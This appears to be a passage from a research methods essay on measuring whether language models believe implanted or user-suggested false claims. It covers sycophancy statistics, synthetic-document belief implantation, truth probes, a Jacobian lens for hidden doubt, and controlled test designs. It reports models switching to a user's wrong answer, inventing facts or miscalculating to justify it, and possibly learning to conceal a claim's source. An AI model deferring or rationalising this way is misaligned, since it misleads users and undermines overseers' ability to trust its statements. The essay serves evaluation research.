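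Each model first answered a neutral version of the question. The researchers then added either a user's opinion favouring another option or a remark that a Stanford professor thought that option might be true. For questions with a right answer, the suggested option was always wrong. The researchers asked for only an answer in one condition and for step-by-step reasoning in the other.

The table shows how often models adopted the suggested answer on questions they had originally answered correctly:

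| Model | User's opinion, bare answer | User's opinion, with reasoning | Professor's opinion, bare answer | Professor's opinion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 14% | 50% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 25% | 51% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38% | 8% | 84% | 21% |

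Reasoning reduced agreement with the user in five of the six models but increased it in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions with a right answer, reasoning removed this agreement in 923 cases and created it in 444, counting all six models together.

A model that agrees less often with a suggested answer may be giving a third answer instead of returning to its original one. With reasoning, Llama 3.1 gave a third answer in 31% of cases when the suggestion was a user's opinion and 37% when it was a professor's, compared with 4 to 5% without reasoning.

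Feng and colleagues also examined the reasoning that three open models wrote before agreeing with a suggested answer. On questions with a right answer, the reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, until the model abruptly chose the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact that favoured the suggestion. On questions without a right answer, the models tended to list only the advantages of the suggested option.

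If the model, in the conversation about the Calder battery, wrote several lines in favour of lithium and then "so it uses sodium", that would be good evidence that it was deferring to the user. An invented reason would be harder to interpret. If the model wrote that the battery's low price proves it contains sodium, and then gave the atomic number 11, its answer would look just like one based on belief.

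To find out when the agreement arose, Feng and colleagues divided the reasoning into ten equal parts and estimated the model's preferred answer from its hidden states in each. When reasoning created the agreement, the models initially favoured their original answer and gradually moved towards the suggested one. So asking a model to reason about a user's claim can produce the agreement that the researcher wanted to investigate.

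### Whether a claim survives a challenge

A researcher can also challenge the claim directly, without requiring the model to combine it with another fact. If the model defends "sodium" but answers 3 when asked for the atomic number, trouble combining the facts becomes a more likely explanation.

Besides using the instruction to distrust recent training and the four-turn debate described earlier, Slocum and colleagues showed models a text that assumed the claim was true and asked them what was false in it.

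Models trained on synthetic documents mostly maintained the claims about events and the subtle technical falsehoods in all three tests, but maintained egregious claims much less reliably. In the debates, they often tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented description. In another test, the researchers pointed out well-established facts that contradicted a claim, and the models often replied that the matter required "a nuanced understanding".

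One of the claims about past events was that Kansas voters narrowly approved a 2022 amendment removing abortion protections, which they actually rejected. When told that its recent training was false, the document-trained model still gave the result as 52% to 48% in favor. A model given the claim only in its prompt described the amendment as defeated.

These tests are better at detecting a model that is playing along than one that combines facts badly. In a further test, where the false answer would have caused real harm, a model told to pretend that a claim was true gave far fewer false answers than a document-trained model, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. In the Calder case, the researcher could describe a warehouse fire and ask which element is burning. A model that says "sodium" only to please customers might then switch to "lithium".

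But a model can also defend a claim because its training rewarded it for doing so. A sales assistant trained never to concede a point about the company's products would pass a debate test without believing any of its claims.

### Truth probes

A truth probe tries to measure from a model's hidden states whether the model represents a statement as true. The researcher runs many plainly true and plainly false statements through the network, records the hidden state after each one, and looks for a direction that separates the two groups. One simple method subtracts the average hidden state for the false statements from the average for the true ones:

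w = average(true) − average(false)

The probe then scores a new statement with hidden state a as

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w·a))

where w·a measures how far the hidden state lies in the direction w. A score near 1 means that the statement resembles the true examples, and a score near 0 that it resembles the false ones.

The informal experiments with small Llama models described earlier used this method. In Llama 3 8B, a probe fitted to statements about translations averaged 93.5% accuracy on other subjects. Fine-tuning could have moved the direction that separates true from false, so the experimenter also fitted new probes to the fine-tuned models. The new directions were similar to the old ones, and true and false statements were still harder to separate than before the fine-tuning on false claims.

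A researcher could apply a probe to "The Calder battery uses sodium", which would test the claim without requiring the model to combine it with another fact. If the researcher instead applied the probe to "The element in the Calder battery has atomic number 11", a low score could again be due to the two-hop limit, because the network might have to combine the claim with sodium's atomic number to recognise the statement as true.

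Slocum and colleagues trained a similar probe on layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B, using 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions. For each implanted claim, they checked whether the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The probe usually did both for the document-trained models, except on the most egregious claims.

The probe also gave high scores to claims that models had received only in a prompt, even though these models often dropped the claims when challenged. A high score therefore does not rule out that a model is playing along. The probe may detect what the model treats as true in the current conversation, rather than a view it would keep in another one.

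### Belief or familiarity

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separated the implanted false claims from true statements. They implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out.

These probes identified most of the implanted false claims as false. The exceptions were the most plausible ones, which were all the events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five before it. This suggests that Llama represented those claims much like facts it had learned normally, at least as far as a linear probe could detect.

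The model did not necessarily disbelieve the claims that the probes could identify. Including implanted true claims helped stop the probes from just recognising subjects from the synthetic documents. But when the researchers examined one probe closely, they found that it relied partly on features associated with hypothetical situations and with how normal a text seemed. The probe may have picked up a difference in style, because the synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

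A probe's score could be misleading in the same way in the Calder case. If the promotional texts call the battery a "revolutionary breakthrough", a low score might come from the unusual language the model associates with it. If they repeat the claim thousands of times in ordinary language, a high score might come from familiarity. A low score for the Calder claim would be better evidence of disbelief if the probe scored the Marlow claim much higher after the model was trained on equally enthusiastic texts about it.

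### Counting words of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to look for signs that a model was repeating something it considered false. The lens estimates which words an intermediate hidden state makes more likely in the output. For each layer, they fit a matrix, J, that approximates how changes in that layer's hidden state affect the final hidden state. Multiplying a hidden state by J puts it in the form the network uses to choose words.

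They then measured how strongly the hidden states pointed to words such as "false", "wrong", "incorrect" and "mistaken", or their Chinese equivalents, while the model produced an answer that assumed the claim was true. If a model repeats something it takes to be false, its hidden states might point to these words even if it never writes them.

The results fitted this idea. When the researchers put a false fact in the special tag in the prompt, the original Qwen3-8B gave a much stronger signal of falsity than with no fact there. A model trained on documents about one false fact gave a weak signal for that fact but a strong one for other false facts. The model trained to accept whatever was in the tag gave a weak signal for both true and false facts.

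A model that rejects a fact normally writes different text from one that accepts it, which complicates the comparison. In those cases, the researchers used text written by the model that had learned to accept tagged facts. A researcher in the Calder case would likewise need to run the model on a passage that treats the battery as a sodium battery, because a bare answer of 3 would contain nothing about sodium for the lens to measure.

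A strong signal of doubt would support the explanation that the model rejects the claim, and a weak one would make that explanation less likely. But a weak signal may only mean that the model is using the claim without evaluating it. The researchers also fitted the lens to the original model, so it might miss doubt that further training had moved elsewhere in the network. Neither a strong nor a weak signal would show whether the model could combine the claim with sodium's atomic number.

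### When training targets the measure

Any of these measurements becomes less trustworthy if the developer trains the model to do well on it. Sutradhar and Roger had this problem because they rewarded a model for acting on false facts without naming the prompt as its source, and their main measure of belief was the share of responses that did exactly that.

If the model had only learned to stop mentioning the prompt, its score would still have risen. The training may have raised g, the chance in the earlier calculation that a model without the belief passes the test, until it was close to c.

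Measures that the reward did not target give some independent evidence, but they disagreed. After the extra training, the model held its position more often when a user told it twice that it was wrong, but it acted on the false facts slightly less often when a question assumed the truth. The Jacobian lens still showed little sign of doubt. The researchers had not trained against the lens, so its result is more informative than the rewarded score, though the training could have reduced the signs of doubt indirectly.

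A belief-propagation test can lose its value in the same way. If the company also rewarded its model for answering 11 when asked about the Calder battery, that answer would no longer be evidence that the claim had spread. The researcher would need to test consequences that the company had not used in training.

### Replacing the bridge entity

Shi's substitution experiment, described earlier, suggests a way to find out which hop has failed. The researcher records the model's hidden state when it reads "sodium" in a neutral sentence, then asks for the atomic number of "the element in the Calder battery" and inserts the recorded state at the end of that phrase. If the answer changes from 3 to 11, the second hop works, so the fault must lie in how the model stores or retrieves the claim.

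The researcher should also insert the hidden state for an unrelated element, such as copper. If the method works, the answer should change to 29, copper's atomic number. If it changes to 11, the inserted state has disturbed the network in some other way. Comparing the original hidden state at that point with the states for lithium and sodium gives further information:

| Original state resembles | Answer after inserting sodium | Likely location of the fault |
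|---|---|---|
| Lithium | 11 | The question does not bring the new claim into use |
| Sodium | 11 | The network identifies sodium, but too weakly or too late |
| Either | Still not 11 | The network cannot use sodium's atomic number at this point |

The last result would make the old answer very weak evidence of disbelief, because the model would probably have failed even if it had fully accepted the claim. The first result was common in Shi's models. It does not show whether the model accepts the claim, because a model that rejected it would give the same result.

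Where the researcher inserts the state also matters. Churina and colleagues took hidden states from a model that had not been trained on false claims and inserted them into one that had, at the last token of the question. This restored the correct answer in up to 56.8% of the cases where the trained model had preferred the false one, but it worked less well when that preference was stronger. The state at the last token may already contain the answer, so the method cannot isolate the first hop of a two-hop question. It also does not show that the trained model still held the old fact, because the inserted state came from the other model.

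Truth probes, the Jacobian lens and substitution all need access to a model's hidden states, so Feng and colleagues could examine internal preferences in only the three open models. A researcher who can reach the Calder model only through a public chat service has to rely on the model's answers, its written reasoning and its response to challenges.

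## How can a test separate not believing from not combining?

A researcher can separate disbelief from a failure to combine facts by asking the same questions about biased claims and about neutral control claims that the model learned in the same way.

One claim is too few for this comparison. Suppose that the company's promotional texts cover 100 batteries, including the Calder battery, and that for each one they name a more marketable element than older texts did. The researcher adds 100 neutral claims about other batteries as controls. The test then has seven steps:

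| Step | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Keep only claims the model can state and second facts it knows | The model lacks one of the facts |
| 2. Build matched control claims | Claims of this kind are hard to use, biased or not |
| 3. Ask the same consequence questions about both sets | The questions about the biased claims are harder |
| 4. Compare bare answers, written reasoning and claims placed in the prompt | The model can't combine the facts internally, or can't recall the claim |
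| 5. Ask forward and reverse questions | The model learned the fact in only one direction |
| 6. Measure guessing and search the training text for answers | Correct answers come from luck or memory |
| 7. Sort the wrong answers | The model used the claim but made some other mistake |

### Choosing the claims

In step 1, the researcher asks the model which element each battery uses and, in a separate question, what that element's atomic number is. The model should answer both correctly in several wordings, and without written reasoning if the main test forbids it. The researcher pairs each biased claim with a control and drops the pair if the model fails these questions for either claim. When Yang and colleagues compared models, they similarly used only questions for which every model knew both single facts, because success rates measured on different questions can be misleading.

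This selection can distort the result. Suppose the model can state 95 of 100 control claims but only 40 of 100 biased ones. Those 40 are probably the most plausible or most often repeated, so the model may use them better than it would have used the other 60. The researcher should report how many claims dropped out, because the result applies only to the claims that remain.

Selection also affects claims that a model adopts from a user. Feng and colleagues found that models gave in to a suggested answer more often when their original answer had been wrong. They suggest that models are easier to sway when they lack confidence. The claims that pass step 1 will therefore be disproportionately about subjects the model knew poorly, so controls about subjects it knows well would not be a fair match.

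### Building the control claims

A control claim should match the biased claim in relation, source, amount of training, plausibility and conflict with what the model already knew. Each of these can change how often a model infers the consequences of a claim, even when it accepts the claim.

The type of bridge entity alone can greatly change how often a model combines facts. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined facts 12 times as often when the bridge entity was a country as when it was a year. If the biased claims had countries as bridges and the controls had years, the model would seem to use the biased claims far more readily.

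The texts about the control batteries need to mention related facts, such as the properties of the elements, about as often as the promotional texts do. Matching only how often each claim appears isn't enough. In one version of the experiment in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, a small network knew the single facts about two groups of people equally well, but could combine them only for the group whose facts the training text had already combined.

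The source matters because models can learn to rely on some sources more than others. In one experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), the training data contained conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from different news sources, along with examples that agreed with one of them. The trained models gave answers that matched the more reliable source. If the biased claims came from brochures and the controls from technical manuals, a model might use the controls more often only because it has learned that manuals are more reliable.

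If both sets use brochures, however, a model that distrusts every brochure would do equally badly with both, and the test would miss its disbelief. Adding controls from manuals would help to detect this.

Unlike the Calder claim, the claim about the Marlow battery doesn't replace an older fact. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) suggests that this could make a large difference. Without extra training, models answered correctly 60 to 75% of the time when the prompt added new information, but only about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing, when it contradicted what they knew.

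A better control would be a third invented product, the Fenwick battery. In older texts it uses lithium, and in newer ones the company has redesigned it to use magnesium, a change that gives customers no particular reason to buy it. Controls like the Marlow battery are still useful, because the gap in results between the two kinds of control measures the effect of the conflict between older and newer texts.

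But conflict may also lead the model to reject some of the redesigns. If it does, it will draw fewer consequences from the controls, and disbelief in the biased claims will be harder to detect. The researcher can reduce this problem by using real redesigns or by checking that the model defends the control claims when challenged.

Plausibility is probably the hardest property to match. Sutradhar and Roger grouped their false facts by how strongly the model's earlier knowledge contradicted them, and paired each with a true fact that had the same subject and form. Many of the true facts agree with what the model already knows, so the pairs aren't matched for plausibility or for conflict with the model's earlier knowledge. A researcher could instead ask the model how likely each claim is before training it, then pair claims with similar ratings.

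Claims with the same rating can still differ in how much of the model's other knowledge they contradict. If the model has learned that the Calder battery has a voltage typical of lithium, that voltage is further evidence against the sodium claim. The model may have learned nothing about the Fenwick battery except its element.

### Controls for claims made in conversation

The controls for a user's biased claims are neutral claims that a user makes in the same way. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* has a partial version of this control. It tested prompts meant to reduce sycophancy, and also checked whether they had unwanted effects when the user's stated belief was correct.

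*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) studied correction by comparing false claims that a model had adopted with matched mistakes it had made without pressure. The researchers then gave the model true or false corrections, with or without verified evidence.

When a false correction came with true evidence against it, only 24 of 115 responses were strictly correct. In a separate group of cases where the model had started with the right answer, 22 of 115 were strictly correct. Without that second group, a reader might have attributed the poor result to the false claim the model had adopted earlier.

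Neither of these experiments asked about the consequences of a claim, and no published test appears to combine all seven steps.

### Asking the questions

In step 3, the researcher uses one wording for every battery, such as "What is the atomic number of the element in the Fenwick battery?" The researcher asks each question in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. The elements in the two sets should be about equally familiar. The researcher should write the questions before seeing any results, since it would otherwise be easy to keep only those that produce the expected gap.

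For step 4, the researcher puts the same questions to the model in three ways: with only a bare answer allowed, with written reasoning, and with the claim stated in the prompt. Comparing the gaps between biased and control claims helps to locate the problem:

| Bare answer | Written reasoning | Claim in the prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | No gap | No gap | The model uses both kinds of claim equally |
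| Gap | No gap | No gap | The model accepts the biased claims but has more trouble using them internally |
| Gap | Gap | No gap | The model does not bring the biased claims into use by itself, either because it disbelieves them or because it recalls older facts |
| Gap | Gap | Gap | The model resists the biased claims even when it can read them |

The second row is the most useful for not mistaking a failure to combine facts for disbelief, because a researcher who tested only answers without written reasoning would see the same gap there as in the third row. The pattern is less clear if writing out its reasoning changes what the model believes, or if the model is only following the text in its prompt. The researcher therefore needs to test the control claims in all three versions too.

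In step 5, the researcher compares biased and control claims separately for forward and reverse questions. If the model can hardly reverse even the control claims, the reverse questions provide no information about belief, and adding them to the total would dilute the gap on the forward questions. Multiple-choice versions, with both sets of batteries among the options, may be easier for the model.

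### Measuring guesses and finding leaked answers

The researcher can measure the guessing rate, g, by asking the questions before the model has learned the claims.

Shi did this with Balesni and colleagues' half-real questions, which ask about real things linked to fictional people. The models had no information about these people yet, but still answered 8 to 9% of the questions correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B answered 17% correctly, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity.

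Guessing could account for 8 points of each score. With those points subtracted, the model managed (17 − 8) ÷ (67 − 8), or about 15%, of what it could have done. Without the correction, the fraction would be 17 ÷ 67, or about a quarter. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction lowers the fraction from 17% to about 4%, so most of that model's apparent success may have been luck.

Shi also checked for guessing by replacing the subject of a question with one that should change the answer. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer to 7.9% of these questions. In the battery test, the researcher could replace the Calder battery with one that uses zinc and see whether the model still answers 11.

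The researcher also needs to search the training text for the answers. In Shi's main test, the training text contained the answers to 31 of the 213 questions, for example in a phrase like "University of Paris". Removing those questions lowered accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from 30% to 20–22%, depending on the model, so the models must have answered roughly 80% of the leaked questions correctly. Accuracy with the original facts fell by only one or two points, so the leak mainly inflated the score for the new claims.

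The researcher should also leave out questions whose answer is the newly learned word itself, here "sodium". *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) counts 1,852 such cases among the roughly 3,000 in a widely used version of MQuAKE.

When the training text is secret, the best substitute for searching it is to search public text. Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion documents for any that mentioned both the subject and the answer, then checked their results with a web search. Models scored about three times as high when the researchers left out this and their other precautions against shortcuts.

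### The score R

The researcher can now compare the two sets of claims while allowing for guesses:

R = (biased pass rate − g) ÷ (control pass rate − g)

The pass rate is the share of questions for which the model gives the expected consequence. R has a simple interpretation if the model uses a fraction s of the biased claims as well as it uses the controls, and only guesses about the rest. In that case,

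biased pass rate = s × control pass rate + (1 − s) × g

and solving for s gives R. A score near 1 means that the model uses the biased claims about as well as the neutral ones, and a score near 0 that it does no better with them than by guessing.

Suppose that g is 2% and the model passes 30% of the control questions. If it passes 28% of the biased ones, R is (28 − 2) ÷ (30 − 2), or 0.93, and there is no sign of disbelief, even though the model got 72% of those questions wrong. If it passes 6% of the biased ones, R is (6 − 2) ÷ (30 − 2), or 0.14, and the low control rate cannot explain the gap between the two pass rates.

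The size of the test determines how much weight these scores can bear. With n independent questions in each set, the standard error of the difference between two pass rates b and c is

√[b(1 − b) ÷ n + c(1 − c) ÷ n]

For n = 100, this is 6.4 percentage points in the first case and 5.2 in the second. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the margins for the 95% intervals below. The intervals for R use Fieller's method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty of a ratio, and treat g as known exactly.

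| Control | Biased | Difference, with 95% interval | R, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 2 points (−11 to 15) | 0.93 (0.57 to 1.50) |
| 30% | 6% | 24 points (14 to 34) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.34) |

The second result is clear evidence of a difference. The first is weaker evidence of equality than it looks, because the model might be using the biased claims only a little more than half as well as the controls. With 1,000 questions in each set and the same pass rates, the interval for R would narrow to 0.80–1.08.

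These calculations assume that every question concerns a different claim. If the researcher asked 20 questions about each of only five claims, the answers would tend to succeed or fail together. The effective number of questions is then

n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where m is the number of questions per claim and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same claim. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.5, 100 questions are worth fewer than 10 independent ones. The margin on the 24-point difference grows from 10 points to about 33, so even that gap could be due to chance. Shi avoided this mistake by calculating uncertainty from whole cases, each with its own new claim, instead of from single questions.

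R becomes useless when the control pass rate is close to the guessing rate. Suppose that the model passes 3% of the control questions and g is still 2%:

| Biased pass rate | R |
|---|---|
| 1% | −1 |
| 2% | 0 |
| 3% | 1 |
| 4% | 2 |

With 100 questions, one answer can change the result from apparent disbelief to apparent full acceptance. If the control rate were exactly 2%, calculating R would require dividing by zero. The researcher should calculate R only when the control rate is clearly above g, and otherwise use easier questions. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can also compare the loss on the correct answers with the loss on shuffled ones, as Balesni and colleagues did when accuracy was at chance.

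The guessing rate may also differ between the two sets. A model asked about an unknown battery probably guesses sodium more often than magnesium, so the researcher should measure g separately for each set and subtract the matching value.

R is not a probability of belief, but the control pass rate can serve as c in the earlier formula for how much a missing consequence should lower confidence.

### Composition retention

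Shi used a related measure called composition retention, which counts only the chains of facts that a model could combine before it learned the new claim:

composition retention = (chains combined both before and after) ÷ (chains combined before)

For example, Shi checked whether a model that could name the capital of the country where gelato originated could still answer after learning that the country was Portugal. After ordinary fine-tuning, retention was 35 to 37% in the three main models (95% intervals from about 27 to 46%) and 42% in the 14-billion-parameter model. Retention was 60 to 66% after editing with AlphaEdit and 68 to 81% with Shi's own method.

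This measure uses each chain as its own control, so the relations match exactly. But the second fact still changes, because the model now needs Portugal's capital instead of Italy's.

However, retention is not directly comparable with R. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's overall pass rate was 56% of its rate with the original facts, but its retention was 37%. The model had correctly answered about a fifth of the questions it previously got wrong, and retention doesn't count those gains. A model could keep the same overall pass rate and still score well below 100% on retention if it succeeded on different questions.

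Nobody had a motive to slant Shi's claims, yet almost two thirds of the combinations failed. A retention of 37% for the Calder claim would therefore be unremarkable. To test for disbelief, the researcher would have to compare that figure with retention for the control claims.

Hase and colleagues calculated exact probabilities for their artificial world, which make it possible to measure how far a language model falls short of perfect reasoning. A matched control is more relevant here because it shows whether the model falls further short when the claims are biased.

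### Sorting the wrong answers

In step 7, the researcher sorts the wrong answers into old answers, bridge entities and others. Suppose that the 6% result above came from these answers, per 100 questions in each set:

| Answer | Control claims | Biased claims |
|---|---|---|
| Expected consequence | 30 | 6 |
| Old answer | 35 | 72 |
| Bridge entity | 20 | 8 |
| Other | 15 | 14 |

The model gives twice as many old answers for the biased claims and names the new element less often. We would expect this if it were still reasoning from the older elements. If most of the extra errors had been replies like "sodium", the model would at least have been producing the new claim, and disbelief would be a less convincing explanation.

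The comparison works only if the control claims also contradict facts the model already knew. In *MIRAGE*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave models new information through a search system. The models' main error was to answer from memory when the information contradicted an older fact, and to make something up when it was entirely new. Biased claims would therefore produce more answers from memory than controls with no older fact, like the Marlow battery, even if the model accepted both equally.

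Old answers can also persist when the correct fact is in the model's context. *TASK Memory* (2026) tested a system that gave models updated facts as text notes and asked questions that combined these with facts from memory. The models answered correctly 69% of the time and gave the old answer 6.5% of the time, which was about a fifth of their errors. Also editing the weights raised accuracy to about 77% and reduced old answers to 3%.

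The researcher should define the categories before reading the answers, because some errors only look like old answers. In one of Shi's examples, a model had learned the false claim that the Irish writer Brian O'Nolan wrote *The Comedy of Errors*. When Shi asked where the play's author was educated, the model replied "Oxford University". Shakespeare is not known to have attended any university, so the answer belongs under "other", even though it may look like a fact about him.

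Refusals need their own category. When Slocum and colleagues asked directly about events after the model's training cutoff, the original model refused to answer about half the time and the fine-tuned model about 20% of the time. They calculated their scores only from the remaining answers. In the battery test, leaving out refusals could hide a difference if the model refused questions about the biased claims more often.

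### Why old answers remain ambiguous

A model could give many more old answers for the biased claims than for the controls even if it accepts those claims, because it may recall the older facts when it answers these questions. Controls like the Fenwick battery can separate this from disbelief only if the model learned their older facts as well as the ones the biased claims contradict. If thousands of reviews describe the Calder battery as a lithium battery, but only a few data sheets do so for the Fenwick battery, the model could give more old answers for the Calder battery even if it doubts the promotional texts no more than the control texts.

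Before training, the researcher could estimate how well the model knows the older facts. Xu and colleagues asked models how likely their own answers were to be true. The estimates were mostly close to 1 for facts the models already knew and close to 0 for new ones, but they may not distinguish a fairly well-known fact from a famous one. The researcher could also record how consistently the original model names lithium across many wordings, or the probability it assigns to the word.

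With enough controls whose older facts vary in strength, the researcher can estimate how often the model gives old answers when the older fact is as strong as it is for the Calder battery. Suppose such controls produce old answers 60% of the time and the biased claims produce them 72% of the time. The strength of the older facts would then explain 25 points of the 37-point excess in the table, and the other 12 might be due to disbelief.
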